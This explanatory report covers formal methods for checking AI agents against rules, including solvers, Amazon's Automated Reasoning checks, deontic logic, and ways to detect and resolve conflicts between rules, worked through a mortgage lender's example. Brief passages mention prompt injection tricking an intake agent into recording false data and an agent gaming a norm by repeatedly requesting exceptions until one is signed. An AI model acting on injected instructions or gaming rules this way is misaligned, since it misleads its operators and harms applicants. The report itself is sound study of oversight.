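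In classical logic, contradictory rules imply every statement, which logicians call explosion. Suppose the rules imply both "approve" and "not approve". From "approve" it follows that "approve, or the rate is zero", since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the rules also imply "not approve", so the other part, "the rate is zero", must be true.

A checker should therefore test the rules first, then the rules with the facts, and then the claim. Hsia and colleagues work in roughly this order. They first confirm that the encoded law is satisfiable. Then they add the facts of a case and the assumption that no penalty is due, and look for a contradiction. In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of the risk-based amount, which put it in a band that requires corrective measures. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but hadn't carried it out. The solver found a contradiction,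 and its core included the capital level, the penalty conditions and the unfinished measures.

The final verdicts, however, are poor evidence that the method would find violations in a case nobody has judged yet. The regulator had penalised all of these firms, so the researchers knew that each case should produce a contradiction. When one didn't, their system revised the encoding until it did. The system's perfect score in a later test, on repairing the violations, has a similar problem because the solver's own output served as the correct answer.

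Testing the rules alone can also miss a conflict. The lender's two rules are satisfiable together because they conflict only for ten-year customers over the ceiling. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives a similar pair from an employer's leave policy. One rule makes full-time staff eligible, and the other makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. They conflict only in cases such as a full-time employee with three months' service asking for leave.

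### Living with contradictions

Paraconsistent logics are designed for knowledge bases that are too large or messy for anyone to remove every contradiction before using them. They drop at least one of the inference steps that lead to explosion, so a contradiction about approvals does not affect conclusions about the interest rate.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built such a system with a language model as its source of facts. The model separately tries to verify and to refute each basic statement, so a statement can be true, false, both or neither. They tested the system on 228 statements about medicines, from which it derived 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, several of them medically serious. For example, it had derived that opioids are not addictive, which the language model refuted. In classical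 logic, any one of these contradictions would have made every statement provable, but this system marked each one as disputed and kept it from spreading.

Allen and colleagues prove that their logic remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the facts. The proof covers only the reasoning from those facts, which may themselves be wrong. In a separate test on factual questions, older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were asked both to verify and to refute each answer. This raised their accuracy score by about six points, but they gave a definite answer to only 50% to 59% of the questions.

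Paraconsistent logic is awkward for the lender because the inference it most often drops, from "A or B" and "not A" to B, is the one the ceiling check uses. An approved applicant must be within the ceiling or have a signature, and our applicant is not within the ceiling, so there must be a signature. A paraconsistent checker could keep working while the manual contradicts itself, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with our ten-year customer.

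### Amazon's checks in practice

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, whose translation step produced the 99% figure discussed earlier, are a commercial version of this method. The documentation lists mortgage approvals as a suitable use. The service treats an answer's premises as the facts and its conclusion as the claim, and it can return any of seven verdicts, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes in detail. The examples below assume an income of 5,000 and a policy that defines "approval is allowed" as above.

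| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | "Debts are 1,500, so approval is allowed" |
| Invalid | They refute the claim | "Debts are 2,300 and nobody has signed, so approval is allowed" |
| Satisfiable | They leave the claim open | "Debts are 2,300, so approval is allowed" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | "The underwriter has signed and has not signed" |
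| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree too much | "Debts are 2,300, counting a loan that is nearly over" |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable in the policy | "The house has a large garden" |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's capacity | A claim that depends on compound interest |

The checker returns a Valid or Invalid verdict with the rules that justify it, and a Satisfiable verdict with one situation in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. Bayless and colleagues give an example where such a situation is useful. A pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. With the usual discount, a processing fee and tax, the price is $35.75. But the park also sells credits below face value, and using them reduces the discount but lowers the total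 to about $35.34, which the pensioner can afford. The solver found this combination, while two of Anthropic's 2025 models accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service works in "detect mode" only. It returns its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them. If the lender's programmers only log the findings, an approval marked Invalid still goes out. In December 2026, AWS announced a separate product, Greenlight, that does enforce rules on agents. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that its enforcement engine runs outside the agent's own environment. It is still in preview, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

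A Valid verdict also covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may well be Valid. The service will probably list "fake" among the words it couldn't translate, and AWS recommends treating untranslated words as a warning. That helps only if the text mentions the forgery, and an applicant who sends our lender a fake payslip is unlikely to say so.

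The service also does not check whether its input is true. Like the lender's ceiling check, it would pass a misread income, or a false one that a malicious document tricked the intake agent into recording. AWS says the checks do not protect against prompt injection, which is the use of instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

A proved conclusion also doesn't show that the agent reached it by good reasoning. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by translating each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and identifying the premises it relies on. This could show the lender that an approval was correct only because two mistakes cancelled out.

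There is little evidence from customers so far. PitCrew (2026), a company that sells agents to financial firms, stated in August that it had encoded 40 policies with Amazon's service and used them across ten working agents. It claims that checking a customer-identification form now takes minutes instead of three to four hours, and that marketing posts clear compliance review in 30 seconds instead of three days. These are the company's own figures for speed, and the statement includes no error rates. PitCrew also contrasts "mathematical proof" with a mere confidence score, although Amazon's service attaches a confidence score to every translation before the proof begins.

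### VERAFI puts the rules in the prompt

A company can also use formal rules without running a solver on the answers. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), who work at Amazon Web Services, did this in *VERAFI* for questions about company accounts. They used AWS's Automated Reasoning checks to turn accounting and reporting requirements into more than 80 formal rules, such as one that defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. The system then puts rules from this set into the instructions of an agent that runs on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and has a calculator, a programming tool and web search.

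With document search alone, a language model answered 52.4% of the questions correctly. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent its tools, which raised the score to 90.4%. Adding the rules raised it to 94.7%, but that 4.3-point gain may be noise. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't state how many questions they asked, but the share of questions for which each search method found a relevant passage is always a multiple of 1/21, which suggests there were 21. If so, the rules improved the score by about one answer. Another language model marked the answers.

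No solver checks the system's answers, although its full name includes the word "Verified". The agent reads the rules and may or may not follow them, just as our compliance agent may or may not follow the ceiling in its instructions. The prompt also tells the agent not to mention rule numbers in its reply, which makes the report easier to read but leaves an auditor with no record of which rule supported which figure. The lender could get more from the same 80 rules by also using them in a solver to check the agent's answers.

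### How hard can the problem get?

Thirty true-or-false variables allow about a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Solvers avoid trying them all by ruling out large groups at once, but no known method is fast in every case. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability for true-or-false variables is what is now called NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method, such as scheduling and route planning. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

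Full first-order logic is harder still. It can express statements about "every loan" or "some underwriter" without listing each one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a first-order formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever on one that isn't valid, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether it will.

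In practice, lenders rarely run into either limit. A loan file is finite, so a rule about every loan becomes twelve ordinary statements for an applicant with twelve loans. Amazon's service excludes "every" and "some" from its logic. Each decision also tends to involve few rules. Hsia and colleagues' cases averaged about 13 variables and 31 constraints, and the solver found the violations in about a fiftieth of a second. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used 85 variables and simple arithmetic to express 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Whole manuals can require many more variables, and Amazon's system turned one 274-page document into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Even so, most of the 5 to 15 seconds that a check takes on average is spent translating the text with language models.

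Arithmetic causes trouble more often. Solvers are good at linear constraints, which add variables or multiply them by fixed numbers. For example, 100 × D ≤ 43 × I is linear. For any positive income, the same rule can be written as D/I ≤ 0.43, but that form is nonlinear because it divides one variable by another. Exponents are worse, and AWS warns that they can make its service time out or return "Too complex". The formula for a monthly mortgage payment has an exponent because interest compounds, so the lender can have ordinary code calculate the payment and give the solver only the result.

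Some checks will still time out. A timeout doesn't show whether the claim is correct, so the lender should treat the claim as not passed and send the file to a person. The checker is then still sound but no longer complete, and someone has to be available to read those files before the letters are due.

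## How can conflicts between rules be found in advance?

The lender's rule about ten-year customers and its debt ceiling caused no trouble until an applicant fell under both, and by then the compliance agent already had the file. To find such a conflict earlier, somebody has to search through hypothetical applicants. They also need a way to record what agents must do separately from what they actually do.

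### The logic of must and may

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright was the central figure in its emergence as a branch of symbolic logic in the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). The basic symbol of deontic logic is O, for obligation, so O(letter) means that the lender must send a letter. Prohibition and permission can be defined from O. Sending a letter is forbidden if O(not letter) holds, and permitted if it does not.

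The symbol is useful because people and agents break rules. If a program stores "the lender sends a letter" as a plain fact, a missing letter contradicts that fact. O(letter) stays true whether or not anyone sends the letter, so the program can record both the duty and the breach.

Standard deontic logic has an axiom that duties never conflict, so if O(p) holds, O(not p) does not. If a manual contains both, the logic implies that everything is obligatory, which is another form of the explosion described earlier. Some newer logics tolerate conflicts by giving up one of the principles that lead to this result, but they can lose harmless conclusions too. Suppose the manual contradicts itself about phone calls, and also says that the lender must send a refusal letter and must give reasons if it sends one. In several of these logics, it no longer follows that the lender must give reasons. Explosion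 does no harm in a search for conflicts, however, because the purpose of the search is to find contradictions.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

Two rules conflict directly if they assign different statuses to the same act. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019) lists three versions, in which the act is both obligatory and forbidden, both permitted and forbidden, or both permitted and obligatory. Only the first forces an agent to break a rule. If one rule permits an agent to phone applicants and another forbids it, the agent can comply with both by not phoning. The manual still needs correcting, because its writers evidently disagreed.

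Indirect conflicts appear only in some circumstances. Some arise from the facts of a case. The lender may have to post its decision to the applicant and also avoid posting anything to an address it knows is out of date. It can't do both if that is the only address in the file. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) notes that research on conflict-tolerant logics has paid little attention to how norms interact with facts like these. Other conflicts arise from limited resources. If the underwriter can review 20 files a day and every exception request needs a same-day review, the lender can't comply on a day with 21 requests.

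Conflicts that depend on timing are harder to spot by eye. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with a care robot. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support. Another forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a certain request from the user. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot still has the last five minutes to comply, but if it comes ten minutes after the call, the ban covers all the remaining time.

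Their program, N-Check, searches for both kinds of problem in rules of the form "when this happens, do that within so many minutes, unless …". To find conflicts that arise every time a rule applies, it gives a solver all the rules plus the statement that the rule's trigger occurs. If these can't all be true together, some rule is broken whenever the trigger occurs. Teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used N-Check on 233 rules from nine projects and found 62 issues, though that count also includes redundant rules and rule sets that were too strict or too lax.

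### Erasing a file that must be kept

Our refused applicant might ask the lender to delete everything it holds about them. Article 17 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires erasure "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the data are no longer needed (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)). But lenders must keep records that could help trace money laundering. A newer law, which applies from July 2027, sets a five-year retention period, which can start when a firm refuses a customer (Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024)).

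The two duties can be encoded in days counted from the refusal, with five years taken as 1,826 days. Let r be the day the applicant asks for erasure and e the day the lender erases the file. "Without undue delay" raises the same problem as "promptly", so the example assumes that the lender's procedure sets a limit of 30 days.

> Erase: r ≤ e ≤ r + 30
>
> Keep: e ≥ 1,826

Using a solver to check whether both rules can hold together doesn't show whether they ever conflict, because the solver only has to find one case that satisfies both. For example, both rules hold if the applicant asks on day 1,800 and the lender erases the file on day 1,826, but they may conflict for another applicant.

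The lender needs to know whether there is any request day r for which *every* erasure day e breaks a rule. Questions of this form, "is there an r such that for all e …", are generally harder for solvers. Here there is a shortcut, because each rule allows an unbroken stretch of days. The stretches fail to overlap exactly when the first ends before the second begins:

> r ≥ 0 and r + 30 < 1,826

A solution now represents a conflict. The solver might return r = 100, which describes an applicant who requests erasure on day 100. The lender must then erase the file by day 130 but may not erase it before day 1,826. To find the cause, the checker fixes r at 100 and searches for an e that satisfies both rules. None exists, and the unsatisfiable core consists of the two rules and the request date. The inequality also shows that every request up to day 1,795 leads to this conflict. N-Check uses a similar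 shortcut for conflicts that depend on the situation, then runs a second check to explain them.

European law already deals with this case. The right to erasure does not apply where a firm needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* explains. When that exception is added to the first rule, the search finds no conflict. The conflict arose because the encoding included the opening paragraph of Article 17 without its exceptions, much as Amazon's system separated an airline's refund rule from its exceptions.

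The warning could still be useful. If the lender's own procedure is only "erase within 30 days of a request", an agent that follows it will destroy records that the lender must keep. The exception is also limited to data the lender needs for its legal obligation, which probably includes the copy of the applicant's passport but not the covering letter. Our encoding can't express this difference because it has a single erasure date for the whole file. With a separate date for each document, the solver would find that the lender can delete the letter and keep the passport copy.

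The choice of logic can also create conflicts that a lawyer would not recognise. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) encodes three duties: to process data lawfully, to erase data processed unlawfully, and to keep data processed lawfully. In the test case, somebody has processed the data unlawfully. An automated prover then derives that the firm must erase the data, and also that it must not. The second conclusion follows because the firm ought to have processed the data lawfully and, if it had, it ought to keep them. This wrongly applies a duty meant for lawful processing to a case of unlawful processing. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) uses the same example and also tests whether the rules imply an absurd obligation to kill a person called Mary. In a revised encoding, they no longer do.

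### Patients with two diseases

In medicine, different specialist societies write the rules, and each tends to focus on its own disease. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* compared 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the heart and kidneys. Language-model agents turned each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action, and a solver compared the conditions of each pair of rules whose actions disagreed.

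In 37 pairs, the two rules covered exactly the same patients. In 115, one rule's patients were a subset of the other's. The remaining 2,442 pairs, or 94%, overlapped only partly. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetics with moderately reduced kidney function, and another excludes it for people whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Each rule is sensible alone, but both apply to a patient with both conditions. The lender's ceiling and its ten-year-customer rule overlap in the same way.

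The count of 2,442 pairs overstates the number of separate problems. A single warning about low blood pressure conflicts with every recommendation that doesn't mention blood pressure, and most doctors would treat the warning as an exception. The solver also tests only whether a patient could logically meet both conditions, not whether such patients exist. Somebody still has to decide which recommendation takes priority, but probably far fewer than 2,442 times.

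These counts come from rules that people had already corrected. When an expert checked 565 of the automatic translations, 80.1% were right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) became a rule for everybody. Such a broad rule overlaps with unrelated rules.

Without those corrections, the system scored an F1 of 0.861 at detecting conflicts, against 0.298 for GPT-5, the best of four language models from 2025. GPT-5 missed over 80% of the conflicts. However, the comparison favours the system. The researchers built the 226 test pairs from its output and then had clinical experts correct them, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts that the system had overlooked.

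### Explaining a conflict to the people who wrote the rules

SLEEC-LLM, the program described in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, finds conflicts between rules by model checking, which explores every reachable state of a finite model to see whether a property can fail. A language model then explains the conflicts, since a solver's output is of little use to a lawyer who can't read it.

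In one example, one rule requires a home-care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, and another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is low. The model checker reports the conflict as a list of events, with a fall, an emergency level, and a series of clock ticks that ends when every possible next step would break a rule. The language model turns this list into a description of the situation and the rules involved.

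Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired two sets of rules in which the researchers had planted faults, one set with the language model's help and one without. With help, both groups fixed all four faults within the 25-minute limit, and one group took half that time. Without help, both ran out of time after fixing two. Two groups are too few to establish how much the tool helps. The study also counted a set of rules as repaired once it contained no conflicts, so deleting the rule about calling for help would have passed the test. Somebody still has to check that the repaired rules serve their purpose.

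### Searching the English directly

The programs described so far need rules in a formal language, and translating rules into one loses some of their meaning. VeriSpec, from *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, leaves the rules in English and uses a language model in place of the solver. The researchers applied it to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave.

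They split the document into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behaviour and any nearby examples or exceptions. Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so they grouped the rules by topic into 32 sets. They left out conflicts between rules of different authority, because the document specifies which rule takes precedence. Anthropic's Opus 5 then read each set five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no behaviour satisfies both, and show that no exception resolves the conflict.

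Two reviewers judged every report, both from VeriSpec and from five simpler methods that used the same language model:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Cost | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 | – |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 | – |
| Original text by section, evidence required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 | $58.64 |
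| Extracted rules by section, evidence required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules by topic, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec: extracted rules by topic, evidence required | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 | $11.12 |

Giving a strong model the whole document produced only false alarms, often because the model missed a nearby exception. Reading section by section found only the one conflict whose two rules were in the same section. Requiring evidence cut the reports from 221 to 13 without losing any confirmed conflicts. This reduction matters more than the table's costs indicate, because they exclude reviewers' time.

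One confirmed conflict is in the Model Spec, which requires models to obey local law and to tell users when they omit something for legal reasons. But a local law could forbid them to mention the omission. A bank could face a similar conflict if it must explain why it refused a loan but may not reveal that it has reported the applicant for suspected money laundering.

Another confirmed conflict is weaker because it is between a permission and a prohibition. A mother who has put her child at risk asks a chatbot to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says that the model *may* be polite to spare people's feelings, and another forbids flattery. The model can follow both rules by declining to reassure her, whereas in the other four cases it must break one. Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed, since there is no complete list to compare its results with.

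### When the procedure doesn't fit the tools

An agent can also fail because a written procedure doesn't match the software behind it. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such mismatches while building tests for agents. A language model uses the same passage of a manual to write, separately, a set of checks on the trace (such as "the credit report comes before the refusal letter") and a model of the tools. The tool model states what must be true before each tool runs and what changes afterwards.

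A solver then looks for traces on which the checks and the model of the tools disagree. Suppose the letter tool works only after someone has recorded a decision. The solver would find a trace in which the agent fetches the credit report and immediately sends the letter. This trace passes the check, but the model of the tools rules it out. Either the check has left out a step or the model of the tools includes a requirement that isn't in the manual. A language model judges which is wrong and proposes a repair, and the solver runs again. In a second search, the solver looks for traces that the model of the tools allows but that fail exactly one check. Such a trace suggests that the check is too strict.

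GPT-5.4 generated 703 candidate tests in six areas, including airline bookings and cabin safety. After both searches, 297 remained, and the researchers removed 12 of those by hand, leaving 285. One language model writes both versions, so shared misreadings are a risk here too, but the researchers looked for them among the surviving tests and found none. Anand and colleagues state that agreement between the two versions does not certify compliance with the manual.

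### What a clean result covers

If a search finds no conflict, that result applies only to the encoded rules and the situations the program searched. Each of these programs leaves some situations out.

The clinical system and VeriSpec report conflicts between pairs of rules. But three rules can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible. Suppose a lender must send its decision within seven days, may not send it before the underwriter has reviewed the file, and may not let the underwriter start before day ten, when the valuation arrives. The lender can comply with any two of these rules, but not all three. N-Check tests each rule against the whole set, so it can find such conflicts.

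Other conflicts appear only after many steps. MANTRA searches traces of up to 16 tool calls, because longer traces take the solver much more time. If each review is one call, the search will never reach the 21st request of the day, when the underwriter runs out of capacity.

N-Check also skips one class of conflicts that depend on the situation. Its designers call this part of the method sound because every conflict it reports is real. Under the definitions used for the lender's checkers, it is complete but not sound, because it can pass a set of rules that contains a conflict.

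The lender should therefore record which rules it searched, their versions and the limits of the search. If it later adds a rule to archive all mortgage files for seven years, the old result no longer applies. The anti-money-laundering regulation requires firms to delete personal data after five years, unless another law sets a longer period. A new search that includes this deletion requirement would find the conflict years before the first file reaches day 1,826.

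## When rules conflict, how is it decided which one gives way?

When a search finds a conflict, the best remedy is usually to rewrite one of the rules. But the lender can't rewrite a statute, and an agent working on a file can't wait for the credit committee's next meeting. Lawyers have three old principles for such cases: the rule from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*), the more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*), and the later rule prevails (*lex posterior*).

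Sometimes conflicting rules can be ranked only by how specific they are. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty in which one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another requires you to eat asparagus with your fingers. We don't know who made these rules or when, but the second is more specific, so it prevails when you eat asparagus.

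### When the principles disagree

Suppose the lender's board set the debt ceiling in 2019, and the head of sales added the rule about approving ten-year customers in 2024. The board's greater authority favours the ceiling, but the sales rule is more recent. Neither rule is more specific, because they only partly overlap. Most lawyers would probably apply the ceiling, but that requires a further principle about whether authority, recency or specificity comes first.

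A harder case would be a 2019 rule that lets trainee doctors borrow up to 50%, followed by a 2024 rule that nobody may exceed 43%. The board may have meant to abolish the doctors' exception, or it may have forgotten about it. The doctors' limit is 43% if the later rule takes priority and 50% if the more specific one does. Both rules came from the board, so neither has the higher authority.

For the erasure request, the principles give a consistent but wrong answer. The GDPR and the anti-money-laundering law are both EU regulations, so neither outranks the other, but the anti-money-laundering law is later and, on record-keeping, more specific. An agent that applied these principles mechanically would keep the whole file, although the exception in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers only the records that the lender needs for its legal obligation.

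Better Regulation's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) lists those records, starting with copies of what a firm obtained in customer due diligence, its checks on who the customer is. The regulation also bars firms from processing data held under these rules for commercial purposes (Springlex, 2024), so the lender can't use the passport copy for marketing. Other laws can add duties. For example, *Guidelines on the retention periods of personal data by payment service providers* (2025), from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, discuss a ten-year period under the country's Commercial Code.

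A resolver should therefore look for an exception in the rules themselves before it applies any general principle.

### Rules with exceptions

In classical logic, a proved conclusion stays proved whatever else you learn. Defeasible logic allows new information to cancel a conclusion, which suits rules with exceptions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, designed a logic of this kind for an assistant that handles personal information. Sharing is forbidden by default. A permission allows it, unless a prohibition defeats the permission in one of two ways:

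A prohibition is "later and broader" if it came after the permission and covers everything the permission covers. It is "narrower or overlapping" if it covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers, regardless of which came first.

In their example, Karli tells the assistant, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. When he asks about them, the permission applies, so the system checks whether the prohibition defeats it. The prohibition came earlier, which rules out the first way. It also covers everything the permission covers, which rules out the second, so the assistant may answer.

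If Karli later repeats her original instruction, the prohibition is later and broader, so her husband gets no answer. She may have wanted that, or she may have forgotten about him, as the board may have forgotten about the doctors. The logic resolves such conflicts cautiously, so a later general ban cancels an earlier specific permission, but a later general permission does not cancel an earlier specific ban.

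Our ten-year customer is over the ceiling. The logic would forbid approval whichever rule came first, because the ceiling and the customer rule only partly overlap.

Olson and colleagues prove that no act can be both permitted and forbidden in their system. This follows almost directly from the design, since the system treats an act as forbidden exactly when it can't prove that the act is permitted. Their assistant answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, but these involved only one kind of act, sharing someone's preferences, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. The result shows that the program follows its priorities, but it doesn't show that users would choose the same ones.

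The logic also reduces every duty to a permission. If Karli says that the assistant *must* tell her children about her health, it may tell them if they ask, but it won't tell them unprompted. This would be a serious gap for a lender, which has to send letters and keep records whether or not anyone asks.

### Rules that attack each other

Formal argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung pioneered in 1995, represents reasons as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each reason to any reason it attacks. A set of reasons is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks everything that attacks one of them. Take three reasons about a loan:

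> A: The debts are over the ceiling, so the lender may not approve.
>
> B: The underwriter has signed an exception. (Attacks A.)
>
> C: The underwriter's authority had expired before the signature. (Attacks B.)

B alone is not admissible, because C attacks it and B does not attack C. A and C together are admissible because C attacks B, which attacks A, so the ceiling applies.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses argumentation to decide which norms apply to agents that learn by trial and error, taking several stakeholders' reasons into account. The thesis also describes norm avoidance, the risk that an agent learns to game the conditions under which a norm applies. For example, an agent that the lender rewards for approvals might send the underwriter exception requests until one gets signed.

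Joyce simplifies the graph by assuming that conflicting rules always attack each other. An algorithm then gives each rule a colour so that conflicting rules get different colours. It scores each colour, for instance by counting how often rules of that colour outrank the rules they conflict with, then keeps the rules with the highest-scoring colour and drops the rest.

This can go wrong even with four rules. Our refused applicant has asked for erasure on day 100, and the lender has two procedures of its own as well as two duties under the anti-money-laundering law:

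The Erase procedure requires erasing the whole file within 30 days of a request, while the Keep law requires keeping the passport copy for five years. The Archive procedure requires keeping every file for seven years, while the Delete law requires deleting the passport copy after five years.

Erase conflicts with Keep and with Archive, and Archive conflicts with Delete. With two colours, the only possible groups are Keep with Archive, and Erase with Delete. Each group contains one law that outranks one procedure, so the scores are tied. Whichever group is chosen, the lender drops a legal duty. Keep and Delete are compatible and would be the right pair, but this colouring puts them in different groups.

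A colouring with three colours could find that pair. Joyce acknowledges a related weakness, that using as few colours as possible can miss the largest compatible set of rules. An improved version of the algorithm restores any dropped rule that doesn't conflict with the kept rules, but here both dropped rules do conflict with them.

Joyce proves that the chosen set is always admissible, whatever the scoring method. But when all attacks are mutual, each member of a set can attack its own attackers, so any set without internal conflicts is admissible, including both of the wrong groups above.

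### Narrowing a rule

Dropping a whole rule is often unnecessary. In *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008) remove only the part of a rule that causes the conflict. In their example, an agent must place a sensor on a grid where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 5 and 45, but a ban covers x from 5 to 60 and y from 15 to 40. Removing the overlap from the ban leaves two strips, one with x from 5 up to 10 and the other with x above 50 and up to 60.

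To do this in general, the program takes the conditions of the rule that stays intact, negates them one at a time, and adds each negation to a separate copy of the other rule. The lender's rules have these conditions:

The ceiling rule forbids approval if the ratio is over 43% and nobody has signed an exception, but the loyalty rule requires approval if the applicant has been a customer for ten years.

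If the loyalty rule has to give way, negating the two conditions of the ceiling produces two replacements:

> Approve if the applicant has been a customer for ten years and the ratio is at most 43%.
>
> Approve if the applicant has been a customer for ten years and the underwriter has signed an exception.

Together they keep as much of the loyalty rule as the ceiling allows. If the ceiling has to give way, the ban stops applying to ten-year customers. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations narrows the duty to erase in a similar way.

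A separate policy determines which rule to narrow. It might specify the older rule, following the principle that later rules prevail. If no policy covers a conflict, the algorithm does the opposite and narrows the newer rule. If a lender forgot to set a policy, its old rules would therefore prevail over its new ones.

The resulting rules are free of conflicts as long as the existing rules were. The number of fragments can grow quickly, though. If a new rule conflicts with ten existing rules that have four conditions each, it could break into 4¹⁰ fragments, or just over a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

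They also keep a history of every change. If the lender withdraws the loyalty rule, the program returns to the rules as they stood before that rule was adopted, then adds the later ones again. This restores anything the loyalty rule had narrowed. An auditor can also use the history to reconstruct which rules applied on a given day.

### Breaking the least important rule

Another approach leaves the rules as they are and chooses the least bad violation. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the decision that breaks norms with the smallest total weight. Under certain conditions, this decision can be found with a MaxSAT solver, a variant of a SAT solver that looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty.

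Suppose the underwriter is ill and the lender has to send a decision letter today. The deadline has a weight of 1, and the ban on sending letters before a review has a weight of 3. The agent chooses the action that breaks rules with the lower total weight, so it waits. But if waiting would also break three other rules with a weight of 1 each, the total for waiting rises to 4, and the agent sends an unreviewed letter. A lender that wants the review to come first in every case must give the ban more weight than all the competing rules combined.

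The logic is called doxastic because it also represents what agents believe. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a self-driving car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car knows about the emergency vehicle but can't tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right could break the rule with weight 2, while staying put breaks only the rule with weight 1, so the car stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have broken neither rule.

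The best decision given the agent's beliefs can therefore differ from the best decision given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two are the same if the agent's beliefs are correct and the norms depend only on those beliefs. For example, one norm could forbid moving right whenever the car can't rule out a cyclist, and the other could require moving right only when it can rule one out. These norms never conflict, so their weights don't matter. The lender could similarly forbid approval whenever an agent can't confirm a signature.

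### Duties that begin with a breach

Some duties arise only because somebody has broken another one. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The automated prover described earlier mishandled one of them, the GDPR's duty to erase unlawfully processed data.

A simpler one is a lender's duty to explain the delay if it fails to send its decision within seven days. There are two obvious ways to write this duty:

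> late → O(explain)
>
> O(late → explain)

The first is true whenever the letter is on time, because an "if … then" statement in classical logic is true when its "if" part is false. But "late → O(burn the file)" is then true for the same reason, so nothing distinguishes the sensible rule from the absurd one until the lender is late.

The second version has a different problem. In standard deontic logic, if you must do something, you must also do whatever logically follows from it. A duty to post a letter therefore implies a duty to post it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. Likewise, the duty to be on time implies a duty to be on time or burn the file, which is equivalent to O(late → burn the file). The second version also fails when the lender needs it, because the logic can't derive O(explain) from the fact that the letter is late.

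Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid both problems by storing "if late, explain" as a separate conditional norm, which creates a duty only when its condition holds. Weights then rank the outcomes correctly. If punctuality has a weight of 2 and the explanation a weight of 1, the penalty is 0 for a letter on time, 2 for a late letter with an explanation, and 3 for a late letter without one. Any other positive weights would give the same order.

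### Could a language model decide instead?

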